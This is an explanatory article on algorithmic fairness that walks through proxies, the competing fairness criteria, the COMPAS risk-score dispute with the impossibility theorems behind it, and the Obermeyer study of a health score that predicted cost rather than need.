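# Algorithmic fairness when firms, users and regulators want different things

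## What firms, users and regulators want from an algorithm, and how fairness is measured

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research and law concerned with how computer systems that predict, rank or recommend treat different people and groups. Banks use these systems to decide who gets a loan, courts to help decide who waits for trial at home, employers to sort applications, and online platforms to choose which posts, ads or products each visitor sees. The field's questions predate this software, and since the 1960s psychometricians have studied the fairness of tests that predict success at school or work, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of the field's definitions.

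Much of the debate about algorithmic fairness is over what a system should maximize and what it means to treat groups equally. The company that runs the system, the people it sorts or serves, and the regulators who supervise it often disagree about both.

### From a goal to a decision

Building a predictive system starts with choosing an objective, the quantity the system will maximize or minimize, such as profit on loans, clicks on posts, or errors in a forecast. That choice is already a moral one. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes "financial-aid leveraging" at US colleges. A college has $20,000 to give away, enough at some schools to cover a poor student's full tuition. If it splits the money into four discounts for richer students who would otherwise enroll elsewhere, they pay the rest of the bill themselves and the college takes in an extra $240,000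 over four years. A system that predicts how each applicant responds to price may serve this objective very well, but it disadvantages equally qualified poorer applicants. A college that wanted the most diverse class with a given graduation rate would build a different system.

An algorithm's builders need something they can record. When they can't record what they actually want, they use a measurable substitute, called a proxy. A lender can't record "creditworthiness", so it predicts missed payments, an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023). An employer looking for good salespeople may settle for high predicted sales. Other proxies include medical cost for medical need, and engagement (clicks, replies, shares, viewing time) for satisfaction.

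*Problem Formulation and Fairness*, by Passi and Barocas, describes how a firm arrived at a proxy. It draws on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at a US e-commerce company in 2017. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. To keep dealers buying, CarCorp wanted better "leads", and the staff agreed that a good lead was a person the dealer could finance. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, so the team fell back on credit scores. Because market research suggested that approval became much more likely above 500, the team narrowed the task to predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. None of these proxies measured whether the loan would be good for the borrower. The project ended because many scores came only as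 ranges such as 476 to 525, and for people in that range the models did slightly better than a coin flip at best.

The choice of a proxy escapes scrutiny partly because it looks like technical work. According to *FairTargetSim* (2024), developers often take the target as given, while managers do not see its consequences. The paper presents a simulator in which a user defines two targets on the same psychometric test data and compares the fairness of the resulting models.

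In training, software searches past records for patterns that predict the proxy. Someone has to choose which records to use. Mitchell and colleagues point out that some measures of past repayment cover only formal bank loans, and so understate the reliability of immigrant communities that lent informally among themselves. Lenders also have repayment records only for people they lent to. The usual accuracy measures give equal weight to all mistakes of the same kind, such as wrongly refusing a loan for a degree and wrongly refusing one for a vacation home. Testing the finished model will not expose a bad proxy, because the test records contain the same flaw as the training records.

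The trained model produces a score, and someone must set a threshold to turn that score into a decision. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $1,500 on a default. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 60%, since 0.6 × $1,000 equals 0.4 × $1,500. If the scores are accurate, the lender makes the most money in every group by approving everyone above 60% and nobody below it. This calculation does not include what a wrongly refused applicant loses. Recommender systems usually sort items by score instead of applying a threshold, and the value judgment is in how much each signal adds to the score, such as a share compared with a click, or a purchase compared with a complaint.

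*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that unfairness arises entirely in the decision rule, because a prediction harms no one until someone uses it to make a decision. This view is useful when the score accurately estimates the right outcome, but when the proxy is wrong, moving the threshold only changes how many people the error affects.

In the last stage, deployment, the builder decides whom the system evaluates and which decisions it can make about them. A fairness test on loan applicants cannot detect that a bank never advertised in some neighborhoods. A system that can only grant or refuse the requested loan cannot offer a longer one at lower interest, which might suit the applicant better.

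### What each party is after

Firms mostly want revenue, low costs and customers who stay. Because these aims leave out fairness, pursuing them can disadvantage some groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) gives two examples from retail. Staples set online prices partly by how close a customer lived to a competitor's store, and low-income customers, who often lived farther away, paid more. Amazon offered free same-day delivery first where many Prime members lived, and so passed over mostly Black neighborhoods even when it served every neighborhood around them. Neither result required income or race as an input. The paper also argues that firms are often mistaken or short-sighted to assume that fairness costs them money, since an unfair system can bring lawsuits and lose customers. That may well be right over several years, but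 a pricing model tuned to this month's sales will not account for those later losses.

The people an algorithm affects want different things in different settings. A defendant wants to be released. A loan applicant wants credit on terms she can meet, because a default damages her record. Someone scrolling through a feed may click on one thing but, when asked, say they would rather see another. What they say they want is their stated preference. Sellers, landlords and musicians who depend on a platform want customers to find them.

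In the United States, the statutes that regulators enforce for decisions about people rest on two ideas. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more and lacks an adequate justification, whatever the motive. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates disparate impact with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. Applicants must first show that the height rule excludes far more women than men. The employer can reply that its workers have to reach the shelves. The applicants still win if they prove that a less discriminatory alternative, such as step stools, would work.

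An employer that tries to avoid liability for disparate impact can become liable for disparate treatment. If it throws out a promotion exam because its results differed by race, it is making a decision based on race, and the Supreme Court has allowed this only where there is strong evidence that the disparity was unjustified.

Regulators also disagree with one another. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, removed disparate impact from those rules effective July 21, 2026. It is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the Act, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over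 the change on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, so banks that lend there face a state requirement that the federal agency has just dropped. Lenders have asked a federal court to strike down the state rule, arguing that it forces them toward race-conscious choices, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

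### Two problems that are easy to confuse

People who call an algorithm unfair may mean that its objective is misaligned, which happens when maximizing it departs from what users or affected people want or what the law requires. They may also mean that the algorithm fails some test of equality between groups, but these tests conflict with one another.

A feed that maximizes clicks might fill everyone's screen with clickbait. Comparisons between men and women would show no disparity, even though both groups were badly served. Fairness criteria can also conflict when everyone agrees on the objective. Suppose a lender, its applicants and its regulator all want loans to go to people who will repay. If the groups it serves have different base rates (the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here repayment), the lender cannot satisfy every fairness criterion at once unless its predictions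 are perfect. This mathematical result became widely known through a dispute over criminal risk scores.

A better objective would fix the feed but would not help the lender, which has to choose one kind of equality over another and defend the choice. A firm that confuses these two problems can spend years balancing error rates on a system whose purpose people reject. Mitchell and colleagues observe that someone who disagrees with a model's goal will not accept a model that achieves it, whichever mathematical definitions of fairness it meets.

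### The criteria, worked on one table

In this invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and we know whether each applicant, including those the lender rejects, would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approved, would repay | 54 | 36 |
| Approved, would default | 18 | 12 |
| Refused, would repay | 6 | 4 |
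| Refused, would default | 22 | 48 |
| **Selection rate** (approved ÷ all applicants) | 72/100 = 72% | 48/100 = 48% |
| **True positive rate** (approved repayers ÷ all repayers) | 54/60 = 90% | 36/40 = 90% |
| **False positive rate** (approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters) | 18/40 = 45% | 12/60 = 20% |
| **Share of approved applicants who repay** | 54/72 = 75% | 36/48 = 75% |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favorable decisions across groups. This lender fails it because it approves 72% of Group A and 48% of Group B. Critics object that the criterion ignores who would repay. Defenders answer that the recorded outcomes may be skewed, or may reflect an injustice that the lender should not pass on. A gap in approval rates is also the easiest for an outsider to see. US employment regulators have used a rough version of this criterion, checking whether one group's selection rate falls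 below 80% of the highest group's. Group B's approval rate is 67% of Group A's, which is below that threshold. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the employment commission's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, which means that people who merit the favorable decision get it equally often in each group. The lender meets this standard because in both groups, nine out of ten people who would repay get a loan.

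Error-rate balance is stricter, because it requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to match across groups. The false negative rate is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, and it is 10% in each group (6 of 60 and 4 of 40). The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get loans, and it is 45% in Group A but 20% in Group B, so the lender fails this criterion. In criminal risk scoring the rates are calculated the same way, but a different person bears the mistake. The positive prediction there is "high risk", so a false positive is a person marked as dangerous who commits no further crime.

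Predictive parity requires that the same share of positive predictions be correct in each group. In the table, three-quarters of approved applicants in each group repay, so the lender meets this criterion. Mitchell and colleagues link it to the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who knows the prediction but not yet the outcome. They link the error-rate criteria to the people being judged, who want the same treatment as others who behave as they do.

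Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same observed outcome rate in every group. If 70% of Group A applicants with a score of 70 repay, then 70% of Group B applicants with that score should too. Calibration is stricter than predictive parity because it covers low scores as well as high ones. Suppose our lender's score had only two values, "approve" and "refuse". Among the applicants refused, 6 of 28 in Group A would have repaid (21%), against 4 of 52 in Group B (8%). The score would therefore be miscalibrated even though predictive parity holds.

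Real lenders cannot fill in the whole table, because they don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. They can measure demographic parity from their approvals and, once they know which borrowers repaid, predictive parity. The other criteria also depend on the missing outcomes, as *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out for equal opportunity and calibration. A lender's reported true positive rate is therefore partly an estimate.

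A fairness criterion also doesn't specify how a lender should meet it. Our example lender could reach demographic parity by refusing 24 more people in Group A. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 48%, but nobody in Group B would be better off. Philosophers and lawyers call this leveling down, which means reaching equality by making one or both groups worse off and neither better off.

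The lender must also decide whether its rule may be attribute-aware, meaning that it uses the protected characteristic itself, or must be attribute-blind. A blind rule is easy to implement but guarantees very little. Where men earn more than women, De-Arteaga and colleagues note, salary carries information about gender, and a model with enough such variables can nearly reconstruct the protected characteristic. In general, the most profitable rule that satisfies demographic parity is attribute-aware, using group membership both to estimate each person's chance of repaying and to set the threshold. However, a lender that sets different thresholds for Black and white applicants invites a claim of disparate treatment.

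### Fairness to users and to items

Fairness criteria for loans don't fit recommender systems well. A feed or a search page ranks things rather than approving or refusing people. It also involves both the people who are looking and the people who hope to be seen.

User fairness concerns how well the system serves different users, such as whether older people get recommendations as relevant as those younger people get. Item fairness concerns exposure, which is how often and how prominently the system shows an item or its supplier. If a shop ranks ten sellers of nearly identical lamps by predicted sales, it may put the same seller first for every visitor. Visitors are content because any of the lamps would do, but the other nine sellers get hardly any customers. Since the system then has few sales to learn from, it is unlikely to move them up.

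## COMPAS: why risk scores cannot satisfy every fairness criterion

In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that a risk score used in US courts was biased against Black defendants. The score came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses more than 100 facts about a defendant, including age, sex and criminal history but not race, to rate the risk of a new crime from 1 to 10. Judges can consult the rating when they decide whether someone waits for trial in jail or at home. That July, Northpointe replied that its score was fair to both races. Both sides supported their claims with figures from the same Florida county's records.

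### ProPublica's figures

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses scores obtained through a public records request for all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept only the 11,757 pretrial cases, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. A person counted as reoffending if a new offense led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missed court dates did not count.

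Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into one "higher risk" category, since Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in both. These are the results for the 6,150 Black and white defendants with two years of records:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher-risk rating | 1,369 | 505 |
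| Reoffended, low-risk rating | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk rating | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low-risk rating | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Base rate** (reoffenders ÷ all defendants) | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| **False positive rate** | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| **Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended** | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

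Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely to have been rated low-risk than Black defendants who reoffended. When only scores of 8 to 10 counted as risky, the false positive rate was three times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. In a statistical model that held prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending constant, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk rating.

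*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identifies an important error in how ProPublica's reporters built their two-year data sets, which a growing number of studies had reused. If a data set contains too many reoffenders, its base rates and predictive values come out too high. The false positive and false negative rates are less affected, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

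### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe relied on the last row of the table. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, which is close to predictive parity. COMPAS was also roughly calibrated. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended, as Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). Northpointe's customers are courts, which would look for calibration. If a 7 meant a 60% risk for one race and a 40% risk for the other, a judge would have reason to interpret the same score differently by race.

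Northpointe also objected to the samples behind some of the reporters' models. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that people with less than two years of follow-up appeared only in an analysis that accounts for time at risk. But the two parties disagreed mainly about which row of the table measures fairness.

Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, translate the two criteria into what an individual would want. Before COMPAS rates her, a Black defendant who will not reoffend has a 45% chance of a higher-risk rating, and she would prefer the 23% chance that a white defendant in her position has. Error-rate balance removes this reason for envy. After the rating, she cares about what people will infer from it. Under predictive parity, the same rating supports the same conclusion about both groups, so she has no reason to wish she belonged to the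 other one. Patty and Penn's formal results assume that people's preferences over outcomes don't depend on their group.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a tool with predictive parity cannot also have error-rate balance when base rates differ. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. In this group N × p people reoffend, and all of them except the false negatives get a high-risk rating:

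True positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

Among people with a high-risk rating, there are (1 − PPV) false positives for every PPV true positives. Therefore:

False positives = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is this number divided by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend. N cancels, which leaves:

**FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ.

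For example, suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and 300 of them get a high-risk rating. Because the PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone rated high-risk, so there are also 200 false positives. These are 40% of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In the group with a base rate of 0.4, 400 people reoffend and 240 of them get a high-risk rating, along with 160 false positives. These are about 27% of the 600 people who do not reoffend. The score identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both, but people who do not reoffend are much more likely to be rated high-risk in the first group.

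In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so Northpointe could not have closed the false positive gap without giving something up. Chouldechova calculates what would happen if PPV stayed at the white defendants' level for both races and the Black false positive rate fell to match the white one. The false negative rate for Black defendants would rise from 28% to around 70%, so most Black defendants who went on to reoffend would have low-risk ratings. Chouldechova leans toward giving up equal PPVs instead, at least in some cases, for instance by setting different cutoffs for the two groups.

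The gap's effect depends on what courts do with the rating. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average racial difference in sentence among people who would not reoffend is that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a 12-month addition and the Broward figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not. If a high-risk rating instead brought help, such as a place in a treatment program, the same gap would favor those Black defendants.

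### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to a yes-or-no rating. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups**, with each score equal to the share of people with that score who reoffend.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
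- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend error-rate balance from ratings to scores. By the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The proof adds up scores. If a group's scores are calibrated, their sum equals the number of people in the group who reoffend. Ten people with a score of 0.7 contribute 7 to the sum, for example, and 7 of them reoffend. The average score in the group therefore equals its base rate, p. Now let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Averaging over the whole group gives:

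(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With a base rate of 0.5, the equation becomes x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 0.4, it becomes x = ⅔(1 − y). Both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which requires perfect prediction, with a score of 1 for everyone who reoffends and 0 for everyone else. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. For example, giving everyone the same score can satisfy all three conditions, but it doesn't help a judge tell who is more likely to reoffend.

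The proof assumes nothing about where the scores come from, so more data or a better model won't remove the conflict between fairness criteria unless the predictions become perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the proof also applies to human decision-makers. A judge who estimated each defendant's risk by intuition would face the same choice.

### What equality costs in Broward County

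Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what would be lost by imposing equality on pretrial detention. In their model, policymakers want to prevent violent crime by released defendants but also count every detention as a harm. Let r be the probability that a defendant commits a violent crime if released, and let c be the harm of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detention is worthwhile whenever r is greater than c, whatever the defendant's race, so the best rule is a single threshold for everyone, like the lender's break-even point of 60%.

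Suppose a court detains white defendants whose risk of violence is above 10% and Black defendants whose risk is above 20%. It will detain a white defendant with a 12% risk and release a Black defendant with an 18% risk. Detaining the second defendant instead of the first would keep the jail population the same and prevent more violence on average. The court can keep making such swaps until the thresholds are equal.

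For the estimates, the researchers took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and trained their own model to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They left race out of the model and found that adding it did not improve the predictions. Each rule they compared detains 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
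|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (equal detention rates) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The baseline is the rule based only on safety, and "low risk" means someone who would go free under that rule. Under demographic parity, 17 of every 100 detainees are therefore low-risk people held in place of 17 more dangerous people.

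The safety-only rule also has a downside, mostly for Black defendants. It detains 40% of them, compared with 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The model behind these estimates treats every detention as equally harmful, although, as the researchers acknowledge, jailing a child's only caretaker does more harm than jailing someone without dependents. It also leaves out long-term effects on communities, and it follows defendants for two years, although the decision at issue concerns only the wait for trial. The 9% is a relative increase, so its importance depends on how much violent crime released defendants commit to begin with.

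A court could avoid part of the trade-off by changing the decision. Raising the threshold for detention would reduce mistaken detentions in both groups, and replacing jail with community supervision would make each mistake less harmful.

### Do unequal error rates show bias?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues hold that false positive rates are poor evidence of discrimination because of a problem economists call inframarginality. A threshold affects people near the margin, for whom a small change in risk would change the decision. An error rate averages over everyone above or below the threshold, including people far from it. Two groups can therefore face the same standard but have different error rates because their risks are spread differently. This can happen even when their base rates are equal, so the problem is broader than the one in the impossibility theorems.

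Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues make the same argument with a medical example in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023). Screening for diabetes benefits patients whose risk is above about 1.5%. If doctors apply that threshold to everyone, they miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes but less than 0.1% of Asian patients with it, because more of the white patients have risks near or below the threshold. Doctors could equalize the miss rate at 0.7% by screening white patients above a 0.9% risk and Asian patients above 2.5%. But then some white patients would have tests that aren't worth the trouble, and some Asian patients would go without tests they need.

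This argument is persuasive when the risk estimates are good but much weaker when they are badly made, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. In their example, 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The designer uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Calibration, which was part of the case for COMPAS, cannot rule this out. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose, but carelessness could have a similar effect, and their own standard model predicted violent crime slightly better than COMPAS did.

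Chouldechova tested how much other facts about defendants could explain the gap in false positive rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and severity of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. The data cannot show whether the remaining gap reflects real differences in risk that COMPAS picks up from its other questions or a fault in the score.

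A complete statistical explanation of the unequal error rates would not settle the moral disagreement about them. People who think fairness means holding everyone to one standard will accept these rates as a consequence of unequal risk, but those who care about how the burden of mistakes falls on people who did not reoffend will object to them whatever the cause.

### Arrests in place of crimes

ProPublica and Northpointe both judged COMPAS against new arrests, which are a proxy for new crimes. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her analysis. According to FBI figures she cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people in the "did not reoffend" rows may therefore have reoffended without getting caught.

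If police catch offenders at the same rate in every group, the missing crimes distort the comparison less. Suppose instead that half of each group reoffends, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 30%. A score that fits these records perfectly will look calibrated but overstate the difference between the groups. The impossibility theorems will also appear to force a choice between fairness criteria, even though the true base rates are equal and no choice is necessary.

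Corbett-Davies and colleagues agree that heavier policing of minority neighborhoods could make white defendants look safer than they are. They think this problem is smaller for serious crimes, citing research by Skeem and Lowenkamp, who found that the racial makeup of people arrested for violence matches victims' reports and offenders' self-reports. If so, policing bias affects the estimates of how much public safety is lost to fairness constraints, which count only violent crime, less than it affects ProPublica's main error rates, which count almost any new arrest.

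### How close a score can come

The theorems are about exact equality, but few people would call a score unfair over a difference of one percentage point. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that the impossibility result has therefore misled practitioners into working on one criterion at a time. They let each measure differ between groups by a set tolerance, then map which combinations of error rates remain possible. With a small tolerance and a moderate difference in base rates, they find many models that come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and PPV together. Their experiments on five real data sets support this. They also find that more such models can exist when only a few loans or job interviews, for example, are available.

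The Broward figures allow a rough check of a five-point tolerance. White defendants had a PPV of 59%, a false negative rate of 48% and a false positive rate of 23%. If those rates stayed the same and Black defendants had a PPV of 64% and a false negative rate of 53%, Chouldechova's identity would put the false positive rate for Black defendants at 28%. Every gap would be about five points, compared with the actual gap of 21 points in false positive rates, so a five-point tolerance is just wide enough, at least on paper. But Black defendants would have higher rates of both kinds of error, and a regulator might reasonably object to a tolerance that always disadvantages the same group.

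Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that as the tolerances for approximate fairness shrink toward zero, the situation must come close to either equal base rates or perfect prediction. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) showed that the impossibility fades smoothly as the conditions loosen. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that the violations of calibration and balance, suitably weighted, must add up to at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the score's average error. That error is the score's average distance from the actual outcome of 0 or 1. With a 12-point difference in base rates, as in Broward County, and an average error of 0.45, the minimum is about 5 points. With a 30-point difference and the same average error, it would be 13.5. The optimism of Bell and colleagues is therefore reasonable where groups have similar base rates, but much less so where the rates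 are far apart.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, go further and replace the bound with an equation. It covers scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For these scores, miscalibration between groups plus imbalance in average scores, each with its own weights, equals what they call the total unfairness budget:

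Total unfairness budget = mean squared error × (one group's share of reoffenders − its share of non-reoffenders)

In ProPublica's table, Black defendants are 66% of the people who reoffended and 55% of those who did not. The designer of a score cannot change that difference but can reduce the score's mean squared error, and halving that error halves the total unfairness. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness methods to the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to raise the total, because they made predictions less accurate. This is a good reason to look for better data before adjusting a model's outputs. A small total doesn't guarantee small gaps between the groups, though, because unfairness toward one can cancel unfairness toward the other.

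### Moving the values into the decision

Many economists think it is a mistake to build fairness into predictions. Gans defends this position in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), drawing on work by Rambachan and co-authors. On this view, a model should use all available information, including group membership, to predict as accurately as it can. A planner, such as a court system or regulator, then decides how much weight to give each group's welfare and sets each group's threshold accordingly. Under reasonable conditions, accurate predictions with well-chosen thresholds can match any result that a fairness-constrained model achieves, and sometimes improve on it. This approach also makes the value judgment explicit, so people can debate it.

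The diabetes study shows that a planner can lose accuracy by restricting a model's inputs. A model without race or ethnicity puts one 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at 1.15%, below the screening threshold, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that score is close to 2%. The loss varies from case to case, since race added nothing to the Broward County model.

A designer can reconcile some criteria by applying one to the prediction and another to the decision. As Elzayn and Goldin note, Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2020 that decisions based on a calibrated score can have equal error rates. But Chouldechova's identity still applies to those decisions. If their error rates are equal and base rates differ between groups, a decision to detain will be correct more often in one group than in the other.

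The greater obstacle for US courts is legal, because separate thresholds for Black and white defendants would probably trigger strict scrutiny, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out. This is the most demanding test judges apply under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. Gans's preferred remedy is therefore the one a court is least likely to allow. It also does not address the problem of using arrests as a proxy.

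In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) let the planner also choose the consequences that follow a decision. The impossibility theorems treat base rates as fixed, but people may change their behavior in response to rewards and penalties. In their model, the planner first equalizes error rates, partly by adding randomness to decisions, and then adjusts the penalties until both groups comply with the law at the same rate. Once base rates are equal, error-rate balance and predictive parity can both hold. However, two people with the same classification may face different consequences because of their group. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, and they don't recommend any particular use of the method. In criminal sentencing, using it to equalize these statistics across races would mean giving one defendant a longer sentence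 than another with the same rating.

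## Health risk scores: predicting cost in place of need

Health scores are easier to check than COMPAS, because hospitals record both what patients cost and how ill they are, while nobody can check COMPAS against crimes that the police never detected. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used both kinds of record to examine a commercial score that helps hospitals decide which patients get extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the score predicted spending instead of illness.

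### What the score was for

Hospitals use the score to choose patients for high-risk care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so places are scarce. Ideally, a hospital would rank patients by how much the program would help them. Since that is hard to estimate, hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most and look for a prediction of future need. The score's vendor used the next year's medical spending as a proxy for need.

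Spending is easy to find in insurance claims. It also mattered to hospitals because newer contracts with insurers make them bear some of the financial risk of their patients' care, according to GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019). Predicting cost was also standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

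### Same score, different health

Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The sample included 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

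To measure illness separately from cost, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, using the diagnoses in medical records. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8. They also compared test results, which show how severe an illness is. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe anemia than white patients. Their diabetes was also less well controlled, a gap associated with a 30% difference in mortality in earlier research.

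The researchers then simulated a correction by swapping white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast, because the simulation used the conditions patients actually had that year, which a hospital can only predict when it fills its places. Models that had to make that prediction raised the Black share by much less.

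### How an accurate prediction became unfair

The model's inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The unfairness began with how much care people received, before any data reached the model. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. Simple averages hide this difference because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 a year, against $7,540 for white patients). Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

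Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transportation, work and child care keep poorer patients from appointments, and that mistrust and discrimination also contribute. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

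A model that predicts spending well will learn that equally sick patients cost less when they get less care. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other can rarely get time off work for appointments and will cost $10,000. A perfect cost model predicts both figures and ranks the first patient higher. If the hospital has one place left in a care program, that place goes to the patient who already gets more care. Greater accuracy would not help the second patient, because her predicted cost is already correct.

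### A fairness check that the score would pass

Whether the score was calibrated depends on which outcome an auditor compares with it:

| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The two groups' costs differ by only 3% or 4%, so an auditor who tested the score against cost, the outcome the vendor trained it to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong. UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sells the score as Impact Pro, made this defense. According to GovTech, the company replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That is true, but hospitals were using the model to find people who needed care.

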